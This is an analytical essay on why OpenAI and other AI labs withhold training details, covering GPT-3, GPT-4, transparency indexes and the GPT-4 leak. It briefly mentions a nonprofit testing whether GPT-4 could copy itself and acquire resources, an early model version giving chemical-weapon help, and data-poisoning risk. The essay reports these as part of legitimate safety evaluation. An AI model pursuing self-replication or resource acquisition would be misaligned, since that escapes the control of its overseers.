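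Greg Brockman saw no conflict between licensing technology and OpenAI's founding ideals. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology and would refuse if a license went against its mission.

Eleven months later OpenAI released a product after all, an API that it said had "pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology." This can be reconciled with its earlier statement, because an API that does many tasks demands less specialized work than an ordinary product. But OpenAI had evidently become more comfortable with selling things.

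Microsoft licensed GPT-3 in September 2020 for use in its own products and services. Microsoft (2020) called the license exclusive and described the model's commercial and creative potential as "profound." OpenAI (2020) didn't use the word "exclusive" in its announcement and stressed that API customers would keep their access. Neither company published the terms, but an exclusive license loses most of its value once anyone can download the model.

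The license made OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights harder to reverse. It can't have caused that decision, because it came three months after the API, though OpenAI had been planning such deals since 2019. OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 after seeing little misuse. Even if it had seen equally little misuse of GPT-3, it would still have had paying customers and an important partner to consider, which is an example of absorption.

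### A quiet paper and a famous product

The API began as a research tool. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee who described the GPT-2 decision to Shevlane, said that around January 2020 some researchers wanted more of their colleagues to try the company's large models, because they learned more about what a model could do as more people used it. Others soon thought the tool might be good enough to sell. "We had this Microsoft agreement," Cameron said, and showing that OpenAI could make money would help the relationship.

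Shevlane regards the API as a strong way to control misuse, but he allows that it may have been mainly a business strategy for OpenAI, "with the protections against misuse coming as a bonus." Cameron's account fits this, since neither of the motives he mentioned was preventing misuse. The colleague who called the API "unfinished business from GPT-2" saw it differently. They may both be right, as different people in the company may have had different motives.

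OpenAI also worried about a race. Cameron said GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out," and that OpenAI held the paper back for some months because of concerns about AI as capable as people. The delay was stressful because another lab could have published first and taken the credit. OpenAI then tried to avoid attention by publishing what Cameron called "a really big, dull paper," which was full of graphs and analysis and had few prominent examples of the model's writing. It published no blog post about the paper.

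The API undid much of the effect of GPT-3's quiet launch. Worldwide Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of July 19, nearly two months after the paper appeared, as early customers shared what they had made. The most popular posts on Twitter showed the model writing working software. A quiet launch makes sense for someone worried about a race, but it conflicts with the need to attract customers to a product. Different parts of OpenAI worked on the paper and the product, which may be why nobody resolved this conflict in advance.

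A lab that mainly feared a race would also have published less of the method. Connor Leahy, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as a student and was by then a full-time researcher, told Shevlane that most people had thought it silly to make language models so much bigger until GPT-3 showed that it worked. He called this "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever." OpenAI's paper gave rivals both evidence that larger models were worth building and detailed instructions for building them.

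OpenAI could publish details of GPT-3 without much risk of being copied, partly because few others could pay for the computing power. Shevlane found that nobody had released an open copy of the full-size model by February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained it. In 2020 OpenAI already had a product, a large investor and some fear of a race, yet it disclosed the model's size, data sources and training settings. None of these three things is therefore enough to explain why it stopped disclosing such details in 2023.

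### What the GPT-4 report left out

The second section of the GPT-4 report lists what OpenAI withheld: the architecture "(including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar." The GPT-3 paper had covered every named item.

| Item | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion weights, plus seven smaller versions | Withheld |
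| Architecture | Number and width of layers, and how they differ from GPT-2's | A Transformer that accepts text and images |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster provided by Microsoft | Withheld |
| Computing power | A chart of the totals and an appendix on how to calculate them | A chart relative to GPT-4 itself |
| Data | Five sources, with the size and share of each | Public and licensed data, most of it from before September 2021 |
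| Training settings | Batch sizes, learning rates and 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
| Energy | A section on energy use | Nothing |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

With neither the size nor the number of tokens, nobody could repeat the calculation above for GPT-4. OpenAI did print the form of the equation behind its performance forecast, which it had fitted to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power:

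L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power and L measures the model's errors in predicting text. OpenAI didn't give the values of a, b and c. It was useful for readers to learn that such predictions work, but they would have to pay for their own experiments to make one. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a survey written as the GPT-4 report came out, found almost none of the details needed to understand the architecture and relied on educated guesses.

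OpenAI was much more open about how it made GPT-4 safer. For example, it explained that it had used GPT-4 itself to grade draft answers against a written rubric, which distinguished refusals in the right style from evasive refusals and from answers with harmful content. It then used the grades as an extra reward in training. OpenAI also admitted that it had accidentally trained the model on part of BIG-bench, a public set of tests, and so had to leave out its results on those tests.

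OpenAI was still willing to publish safety methods and some embarrassing facts. It held back mostly information about how to build a model as capable as GPT-4. Its Charter had suggested this division in 2018, and a commercial company would also choose it.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the GPT-4 report more favorably, as a precedent for presenting test scores, safety information and limitations together. Many later reports do follow this format. But the GPT-3 paper had already discussed limitations, misuse and bias over several pages, alongside the method. The GPT-4 report's system card added much more detail about risks, but the bigger novelty was that a lab could publish a 98-page report on its best model with hardly any information about how the model was built.

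Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, objected at once that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contents of its training data. Schmidt, an executive at Nomic AI, told Vincent that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail, just as he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. This objection is also about safety, which complicates OpenAI's explanation, because withholding the data may hinder a few attackers but also hinders anyone trying to use the model carefully.

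### A sentence with two reasons

OpenAI explained all these omissions in a single clause, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." It didn't say which reason applied to which item, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI considered the number of chips dangerous, commercially valuable or both. In 2020, it had explained each of its reasons for the API separately.

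The phrase "safety implications" doesn't distinguish misuse from a race between labs either. If OpenAI meant a race, its two reasons largely overlapped, since "the competitive landscape" already implies that other labs might catch up.

The wording also sets no limit on the secrecy. "Or similar" covers anything else OpenAI might prefer to omit. The stated reasons concern large models in general, so they apply at least as well to GPT-4's successors. In 2019 OpenAI promised to reconsider the GPT-2 decision within six months, and it then published its reasons for each release. For GPT-4 it set no date and gave no conditions for publishing more.

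OpenAI acknowledged that competition and safety had to be weighed against "the scientific value of further transparency," and said it would seek advice on how to do this. That is candid, but it also means that OpenAI withheld the details before deciding how to weigh these considerations.

### What Sutskever said about the two reasons

The best evidence on how much each reason mattered comes from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who told Vincent the day after the launch that safety was "not yet as salient" a reason as competition. He described competition as a current concern, saying that GPT-4 had taken "pretty much all of OpenAI working together for a very long time" and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. His comments on safety were mostly about the future. He said the models were becoming more potent and that at some point it would be easy to cause a great deal of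 harm with them.

Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied. He said that if AI was eventually going to be extremely powerful, open-sourcing it made no sense, and he expected this to be "completely obvious to everyone" in a few years. This is an odd account of the change, because in his 2016 email he had defended openness as a temporary way to recruit and had already planned to reduce it.

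Sutskever was explaining why a lab shouldn't hand over a very powerful model. But OpenAI had withheld the weights of its language models since GPT-3, and in March 2023 it began withholding the method too. A reader could accept his argument about dangerous models and still ask why a report shouldn't mention how many layers GPT-4 has.

He returned to the subject in a talk at Stanford, excerpted in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a clip dated April 26. He began with the case for openness, that it keeps a few companies from controlling a powerful technology, and granted that there were "near-term commercial incentives" against it. His safety argument was about a future AI that could set up a biological research lab by itself, including renting the space and hiring the technicians. He thought releasing such an AI would be obviously irresponsible, but that for less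 capable models "open sourcing is a great thing."

The interviewer then asked whether OpenAI had closed its research for this reason or because it needed Microsoft's money. Sutskever said that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the driver. "Right now, it is indeed in the competitive phase," he said. He predicted that as capabilities grew, safety would one day be "the obvious and immediate driver."

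These statements are strong evidence because they were inconvenient for OpenAI. The report had mentioned both safety and competition without ranking them, but Sutskever twice put competition first, about six weeks apart. The second time, at Stanford, he had just been offered the more flattering explanation that he had acted to protect the public.

He thought openness was good for models below some level of capability, and that current models were still below the level at which safety would be the main reason for secrecy. Taken literally, his position implies that OpenAI could have published much more about GPT-4 in 2023 on safety grounds alone.

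But others at OpenAI may have worried more about safety than Sutskever did, and "not yet as salient" means that safety counted for something. His prediction was also convenient for OpenAI, because if competition justifies secrecy now and safety will justify it later, there is never a time to publish. A lab can sincerely hold both views, but it would be wise to ask itself whether it would find the safety argument as convincing if it had no commercial reason for secrecy.

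### Months of testing

OpenAI had been working on GPT-4's safety since early August 2022, seven months before it released the model. It hired more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behavior. Some compared GPT-4 with a search engine on questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research. An early version explained how to make a dangerous chemical from simple ingredients, but the released version refused. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, but it couldn't retrain the model for that purpose and never had the final version.

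Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* supports the claim that this work began early. In it, an outside tester describes trying GPT-4 when it was new, asking whether OpenAI had a safety review, and then joining the review.

Keeping its best model off the market for months must have done OpenAI some commercial harm, and a company that used safety only as a cover would have had little reason to do it. But the harm was smaller than a similar delay would cause later, because OpenAI released ChatGPT, with a weaker model, during the delay, and Google had no public chatbot until after GPT-4 came out. The delay was also only partial. Microsoft's Bing Chat turned out to have been running GPT-4 before the official launch, and there had been the unreviewed test in India.

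More importantly, the testing concerned releasing the model, not publishing its method. It is good evidence that people at OpenAI cared about safety, but little evidence of why they left out the number of chips. A drug company can test a medicine thoroughly to protect patients and still keep the manufacturing process secret for commercial reasons.

### What the system card says about a race

The system card discusses a race between labs more directly, in a section on "acceleration risk". OpenAI worried that competition could lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring advanced AI sooner. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

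OpenAI also recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the launch, such as its timing or publicity, would affect the race. They expected that delaying the launch another six months or announcing it more quietly than GPT-3 would slow the race. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later refused OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, was one of four employees credited with this work.

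OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the extra six months. It reported the forecast but didn't explain why it hadn't followed it. About publicity, it said only that it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet doesn't help much when people can easily see what a new model does. GPT-3's release through the API had shown the same thing in 2020.

A company may reasonably decide that a forecast doesn't justify a long delay, and OpenAI called the forecasting methods experimental. It also deserves some credit for publishing advice that made its decision look worse, when it could have left the forecast out.

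The section is still a poor explanation for the missing details, because it doesn't mention them. If OpenAI withheld GPT-4's method to slow a race, this was the natural place to say so. Its examples of what the forecasters considered were timing, publicity and the method of commercialization, and nothing in the section suggests that anyone asked them how publishing the method would affect rivals. (It does list the unwritten knowledge that passes between scientists among the things that can speed up a race, so the idea can't have been far from its authors' minds.)

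Of the two possible ways to slow a race, OpenAI chose secrecy over a longer delay. Waiting six more months would have delayed its income from GPT-4 and let competitors come closer, while keeping the method secret protected that income. Its earlier delay shows that it was willing to give up some income for safety, but once a rival like Google was hurrying to catch up, it kept only the kind of restraint that also helped its business.

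### Did OpenAI consult anyone?

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report that it planned to share further technical details with "additional third parties," who would advise it on whether competitive and safety concerns outweighed the scientific value of disclosure. This could have been an important check, since outsiders who had the details could have judged which ones were dangerous to publish.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever did this. It doesn't seem to have named the third parties or published their advice. According to Vincent, it gave some universities and research institutions access to its models, but they could use the models without learning how they were built.

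Later public disclosures also don't show whether OpenAI carried out its 2023 plan to inform advisers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a set of transparency scores for GPT-4 from May 2024, still marked basic facts about the training data as undisclosed. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for explaining how it acquired data for newer models. OpenAI had again offered little beyond a general mention of public data, data from partners, and material from users and trainers. But the plan didn't require telling the public anything, so OpenAI could have consulted several people in private and then followed advice to publish nothing.

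If OpenAI did consult advisers, it could easily have said so, and said how many there were and what sort of details they saw, without revealing the details themselves. Its silence makes the plan weak evidence for the safety explanation, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere about the plan.

### Which explanation fits

The GPT-3 decision fits the reinforcement explanation best. People at OpenAI who wanted to control misuse and people who wanted revenue could support the same API, and the Microsoft license then gave the company a lasting reason to keep the weights private. The evidence for this is moderately good, but it would be stronger with a record of whether OpenAI considered releasing GPT-3 and what changed its mind. Revenue alone might have been enough, since it seems unlikely that a company that needed so much computing power would give away the first thing it had to sell.

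Competition clearly explains GPT-4's missing details better than safety does. Even if OpenAI had not feared misuse or a race, many competitors would still have been eager to copy a model that nearly all its staff had worked on, and it would very likely have published much the same report. Without those competitors, its main reason to withhold details would have been a danger that its chief scientist placed mostly in the future. It might then have withheld a few details, but probably not the whole list.

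Competition also explains the change since 2020 better than safety does. ChatGPT had made a lead much more valuable, and the companies that could now afford to copy a published method were OpenAI's direct competitors. The models had also become more dangerous, but by Sutskever's account safety was not yet the main reason for withholding details.

Secrecy had also become less damaging to OpenAI's hiring. OpenAI had once recruited by promising openness, and now Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, was making the same promise to recruit its staff. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he publicly offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source AI. OpenAI evidently thought it could risk losing staff to such offers.

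The idea that safety was a cover for commercial motives fits the GPT-4 report less well. The safety reason OpenAI gave probably didn't change what the report left out, but OpenAI would hardly have named its commercial motive first if it were trying to hide it.

The safety reason may still have helped OpenAI a little. William Falcon, who ran the company Lightning AI, accepted the secrecy as a business decision but called it a "bad precedent" for the field. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons for withholding details were good, although she didn't think companies should make such decisions alone. The reinforcement explanation predicts reactions like hers, but OpenAI withheld the details despite loud complaints, and one sympathetic expert doesn't show that it needed the safety argument to do so.

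This conclusion relies heavily on what one man said in two interviews. OpenAI staff messages from the weeks before the launch about why to take the model's size out of the report would be better evidence, but none seem to have become public.

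## Whether the withheld details are the dangerous ones

The GPT-4 report gave competition and safety as its reasons for leaving out details, but didn't specify which reason applied to each detail. Outsiders can try to work this out by asking whether each detail would help an attacker, a rival lab or a person judging the model's risks.

Most of the details that leading labs withhold would help competitors much more than attackers, so misuse is a poor explanation for secrecy about methods. The concern that publishing would speed up a race between labs is harder to rule out.

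### Who could use each item

| Item | Lab worried about misuse | Lab worried about a race | Lab worried about competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| Computing power | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| Data sources | Publish most, but not sites that attackers could tamper with | Withhold | Withhold, partly to avoid lawsuits |
| Data labor | Publish | Publish pay and conditions | Withhold contractors' names and anything embarrassing |
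| Training method | Publish most of it | Withhold | Withhold |
| Energy use | Publish | Withhold exact figures | Withhold exact figures |
| Safety test results | Publish, without instructions for causing harm | Publish | Publish the flattering ones |
| Weights | Withhold if the model is dangerous | Withhold | Withhold if it sells access |

Withholding a model's weights reveals little about a lab's motive, because a lab that sells access to a dangerous model should keep them private whether it fears misuse, a race between labs or lost sales. Withholding the model's size, computing power and training method is more informative. An attacker who learned these details would still need a fortune to train a copy of a large model, unless the method made training much cheaper. A rival lab does have the money, and the details would save it time. But a lab would withhold them whether it feared a race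 or lost sales, so they can't separate those two motives.

Energy use looks harmless, and it mainly interests people who study AI's effect on the environment. But a rival could use it to estimate computing power. A scoring example in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* assumes that one type of Nvidia chip performs 3.74 × 10²¹ operations per megawatt-hour. If a lab reported that training on those chips took 13,000 megawatt-hours, a rival could calculate

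13,000 × 3.74 × 10²¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

The estimate would be rough, since chips seldom run at full speed, but it would be good enough for planning. So a lab has a commercial reason to hide an energy figure that would be useless to an attacker.

OpenAI said that the people who wrote, labeled and graded training examples for GPT-4 received a market wage and could refuse unpleasant tasks. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI credit for describing these protections but none for the workers' employers, locations or wages, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. A competitor might want to know which contractors OpenAI used. Disclosing the wages seems unlikely to help anyone attack people or build a stronger model, so neither safety reason explains why OpenAI withheld them.

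Statistics on how people use a model are similar. They would help outsiders judge its risks and help competitors find customers, but would do little to speed up a race. Items like these are the best way to tell whether a lab is withholding details out of concern about a race or for commercial reasons.

### How the Transparency Index scores companies

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. Two researchers score every answer separately and then discuss their disagreements. Each company can respond before the scores become final, and in 2025 these exchanges raised the average score by almost 10 points. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency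 Index*, the researchers also publish their scoring rules and a justification for each score, so anyone can dispute the scores.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

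The averages are hard to compare. The 2024 average rose largely because companies filled in their own reports and revealed new information on about 17 questions each. For 2025 the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged and wrote 55 new ones.

Individual answers are better evidence that labs have become less open. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a provider. AI21 Labs, which still scored well, disclosed in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but it gave no figure for its next model. Wan and colleagues link such changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. That is plausible, though the name of a cloud provider would help a competitor little and an attacker even less. OpenAI may simply have become used to disclosing less.

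Training data has been the most serious gap in all three editions. In 2025, companies earned an average of 15% of the points for describing the data's size, languages and other properties. They earned 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact on society. They did best on the safeguards they offer to customers (75%) and on their rules for acceptable use (69%).

### What companies disclosed in 2025

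Wan and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, with these results for some of the questions:

| Information about the flagship model | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Provider of the computing power | 9 |
| How the company protects the weights from theft | 8 |
| The weights themselves | 5 |
| Amount of training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
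| Evidence of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 |
| Energy used in the final training run | 2 |
| Sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Code for training the model | 1 |

More companies described how they protect their weights than how much energy they used, although a thief would be much more interested in the security measures. Wan and colleagues think a general description of these measures gives away little, and they are probably right. So companies can evidently be open about a sensitive subject without revealing the dangerous parts, and could do the same for data or computing power.

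The gap in disclosure between capability tests and risk tests is harder to explain by a safety motive. Good capability scores help sell a model. Risk results are more useful to people deciding whether to trust it, but Wan and colleagues point out that publishing them could also expose the company to lawsuits. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Concern about misuse could explain why some of this material is withheld, since the prompts in a test of biological weapons knowledge might themselves be dangerous.

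IBM scored 95 out of 100 and disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million to build. It sells mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what data a model was trained on before they build on it. Companies with mostly business customers earned about five times as many points for disclosing their resources as other companies. So a commercial interest can also favor openness, as it did when labs used papers to recruit. IBM's example doesn't show that the makers of the most powerful models could disclose as much, because attackers and rivals have less to gain from the details of a $10 million model.

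Stanford HAI concludes from the wide range of scores that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than on shared incentives. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score and see little benefit in a high one, which would be a shared incentive.

An index like this measures only disclosure, so a company gets the same zero whether it withheld a number to protect the public, to keep it from a competitor, or because nobody had time to look it up. The questions also leave out the most dangerous things a lab might know, such as a working way to get weapons instructions out of its model, so a lab could keep many such secrets for good reasons without affecting its score.

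### The reasons companies gave

Some companies told the researchers why they withheld particular items, which comes closer to showing motive. Google gave the most specific explanations, which appear in Stanford CRFM's report on the Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

Google said that details of its training data could help with "data poisoning," in which an attacker plants harmful material where a lab will collect it. An attacker would need to know which sites to tamper with, so this is a good reason not to publish an exact list of sites. It is a weaker reason to hide the total amount of data or the share in each language. Google gave no reason for withholding those figures or the sources of its licensed data.

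Google's first reason for not disclosing computing power was trade secrets, and its second was the chance that someone could reverse-engineer the model and find security flaws. It called the model's cost "highly confidential business information" that could reveal its plans to competitors. It said that measuring energy use precisely wasn't technically feasible yet and that the industry had no standard method. Both points may be true, but the index accepts estimates, and IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed their figures.

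Anthropic's answers are more surprising. For 27 of the 100 questions, it said the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property." At least for computing power and training methods, it could have repeated the safety reason it gave in 2023, that it didn't want to speed up AI progress, and it would have looked better. This is good evidence that commercial reasons mattered to a company unusually concerned with safety. But Anthropic used the same stock sentence for all 27 items and may not have considered each one carefully, so its answers aren't evidence that commercial reasons were the only ones.

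Like Meta, other developers give away a model's weights but say little about how they made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Copyright and competition explain this omission much better than concern about misuse does.

### Safety research in the open

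If labs withhold methods for the public's sake, they should still share research that makes AI safer, and to a large extent they do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counted 2,157 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 383 (about 18%) concerned safety or reliability, compared with 13% at six leading US universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities did.

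The companies wrote mostly about the work they do before release, testing models and making them behave as intended. Only 4% of their papers covered areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or the companies' own legal liabilities. The universities didn't do much better, at 6%, but they can't see how people use commercial models. The companies have records of this use and could learn more from them than anyone else.

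The study attributes this to commercial incentives, because findings about harm from a product could put off customers or attract regulators. That explanation fits the low scores for usage data in the Transparency Index, Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, and OpenAI's reported sidelining of research on ChatGPT's influence. But a company may have published few papers on a subject because it did little research on it, not because it hid the results. The 18% figure isn't proof of generosity either, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company may want credit for work it needed to do anyway.

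### Long system cards with gaps

System cards have become very long. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards and reports that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Comparing the models was still difficult, because labs often ran different tests, or the same test with different tools and settings. A lab may have a good reason to invent a test when the old ones no longer capture the risks it worries about. But if every lab does this, readers can't tell which model is safer, even with a great deal of safety information.

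Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, tried to measure how complete such documents are. They searched for public information on 50 models and had three language models vote on whether each topic was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Risks and safety tests made up 45% of the total score. A few leading developers scored about 80%, while most scored below 60%. The largest gaps concerned deception by the model, false statements and child safety, on which the 50 models together lost 148, 124 and 116 points, out of 200 for each topic.

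Outsiders need information on those topics to judge a model, and a general account of the results would rarely help an attacker. The figures for individual companies are less reliable. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the developers that reached 80%, but xAI scored only 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index that same month. The two studies covered different models, and the index gives more weight to training resources. Even so, Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, a later xAI model, as the first Grok with any extensive documentation, so the language models' votes may have inflated the scores.

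Complete reporting also doesn't make a test rigorous. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to report AI tests, warns that developers could present a high completeness score as proof that their tests were rigorous.

Labs can also publish safety information too late to be of much use. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a key safety report, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. A technical report appeared later. Fear of misuse would have been a reason to delay the model until the report was ready. Releasing the model first suggests that Google cared more about launching on time.

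A better example is the program OpenAI released in November 2026 to recognize images of child sexual abuse, along with detailed results of its tests. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that online platforms had relied on a few such programs whose makers revealed very little about how well the programs worked. Offenders would like to know what a detector misses, which is a reason for secrecy, but platforms need the same information to use the detector well, and Rodriguez and colleagues think publishing it makes children safer. OpenAI was willing to publish in this sensitive area, where it had little revenue to protect.

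### Hundreds of proofs from an undisclosed method

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

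OpenAI published a very large number of results but not the model or method behind them. This matters less for mathematicians than in most fields, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how it was found. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. But readers can't check the results of safety tests without details of the tests and the training data.

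A lab that feared misuse could publish most of these proofs, since few people can do harm with pure mathematics. A lab that feared competitors would also publish them, because they advertise the model without explaining how to build it. Publishing them is less consistent with a fear of speeding up the race between labs. GPT-3 had shown that rivals can learn a lot just from seeing what is possible, and OpenAI's own forecasters had expected a quieter launch of GPT-4 to slow the race. By posting 722 papers at once, OpenAI showed every other lab how far ahead it was. It may have decided that the benefit to mathematics was worth it, which would be a respectable reason, but then its fear of a race was not strong enough to keep it from showing off the results.

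## Whether secrecy slowed rivals

Secrecy about methods has probably delayed small groups by months and well-funded labs by weeks. The short delay for well-funded labs is a problem for both the race argument and the commercial one, which are mainly about those labs. These estimates are rough because nobody can observe how fast the same labs would have moved if the methods had been published.

### What GPT-3's details were worth

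Ben Cottier, who forecast in 2022 that labs would become more secretive, also tried to measure how much publication had helped GPT-3's imitators. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he spent about 500 hours on the project, which included case studies of GPT-3 and eight other models. He consulted about 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. For some of the models, he estimated how much sooner or later they would have appeared if other labs had published more or less. He acknowledges that many of these estimates are guesses with wide ranges.

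Cottier estimated that publishing GPT-3's hyperparameters, or training settings, saved an imitator about 8% of the computing cost of copying the model (his 90% interval is 1% to 20%), or roughly $440,000. Labs usually find good settings by training smaller models and looking for a pattern. He guessed that this takes about 16% of the computing cost of a new model like GPT-3, then halved the figure because imitators without GPT-3's settings could still have started from those of similar models.

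Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished its 20-billion-weight model two months sooner, and Meta would have finished OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, two weeks sooner. EleutherAI's volunteers, most of them far from full-time, worked for about 14 months, while Meta's logbook covers about 11 weeks. The missing code therefore delayed each project by about a sixth of its length, and Meta's delay was shorter because its whole project moved faster.

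Money made a bigger difference. Meta could have paid $440,000 to test training settings itself, given that Cottier estimated its total computing cost at about $6 million. EleutherAI considered such a search intractable at its model's scale, so it based its settings on GPT-3's. Cottier's guesses of the time this saved range from two weeks to a month.

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thought they lacked only the insight that such a model would be so useful, and that larger ones would be predictably better. DeepMind built a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. If OpenAI had never published GPT-3 or the research behind it, Cottier guessed that someone else would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

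A lab can't easily sell a model while hiding that it works. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest help to imitators, ahead of sponsored computing power and open-source tools. A lab that launches a product therefore gives its strongest rivals the information they can use most, even if it says nothing about the method. Keeping everything about the model secret slows rivals more. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, and he thought both delays slowed others significantly.

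### The GPT-4 leak

All nine developers in Cottier's study published their designs and settings, so he couldn't observe what happens when a lab hides them. OpenAI hid GPT-4's design and settings, but apparently they stayed secret for only about four months.

In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, said that GPT-4 combined eight networks of 220 billion weights each. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports that Soumith Chintala, an AI engineer at Meta, said he might have heard the same and guessed that such information "is passed around but no one wants to say it out loud."

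On July 10, Patel and Wong (2023) published a fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They sold the details to subscribers, and someone soon posted them on Twitter. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion weights and was trained on 13 trillion tokens at a cost of about $63 million. It was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, in this case two of 16 blocks with about 111 billion weights each. OpenAI didn't confirm any of this, and the two accounts differ on the number of blocks, though their figures for total weights nearly match.

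With these figures, outsiders could do the calculation that the GPT-4 report had ruled out. Counting only the two active blocks, training took about

6 × 2 × 111 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations,

or 55 times as many as GPT-3. The research institute Epoch AI lists a similar figure, 2.1 × 10²⁵, though it may have relied on the same leak.

Patel and Wong thought OpenAI had hidden GPT-4's design because others could replicate it, and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several other companies to match the model soon. On one set of machine-learning tasks, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus clearly surpassed GPT-4 a year after its release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, matched it a few months later.

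| Model | How much of the method OpenAI published | Time until others matched it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Nearly all | DeepMind built Gopher in 7 months but announced it after 19; Meta released OPT-175B after 23 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Almost nothing | Claude 3 Opus came out after 12 months and Llama 3.1 405B after 16 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Very little | DeepSeek-R1 came out after 4 months and matched it on some tests |

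Going by public release dates, rivals took longest to match the model whose method had been published. Publication can hardly have slowed them, so other factors must have mattered more than secrecy. ChatGPT gave every large company a reason to hurry, and better chips made training cheaper. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy two years later.

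Not knowing GPT-4's architecture evidently wasn't what held Meta back. Meta had a year to use the leaked design but built Llama 3.1 405B as a simpler network that uses every weight to process every token. Still, rivals might have matched GPT-4 even sooner if OpenAI had published its method.

### Staff, old ideas and open labs

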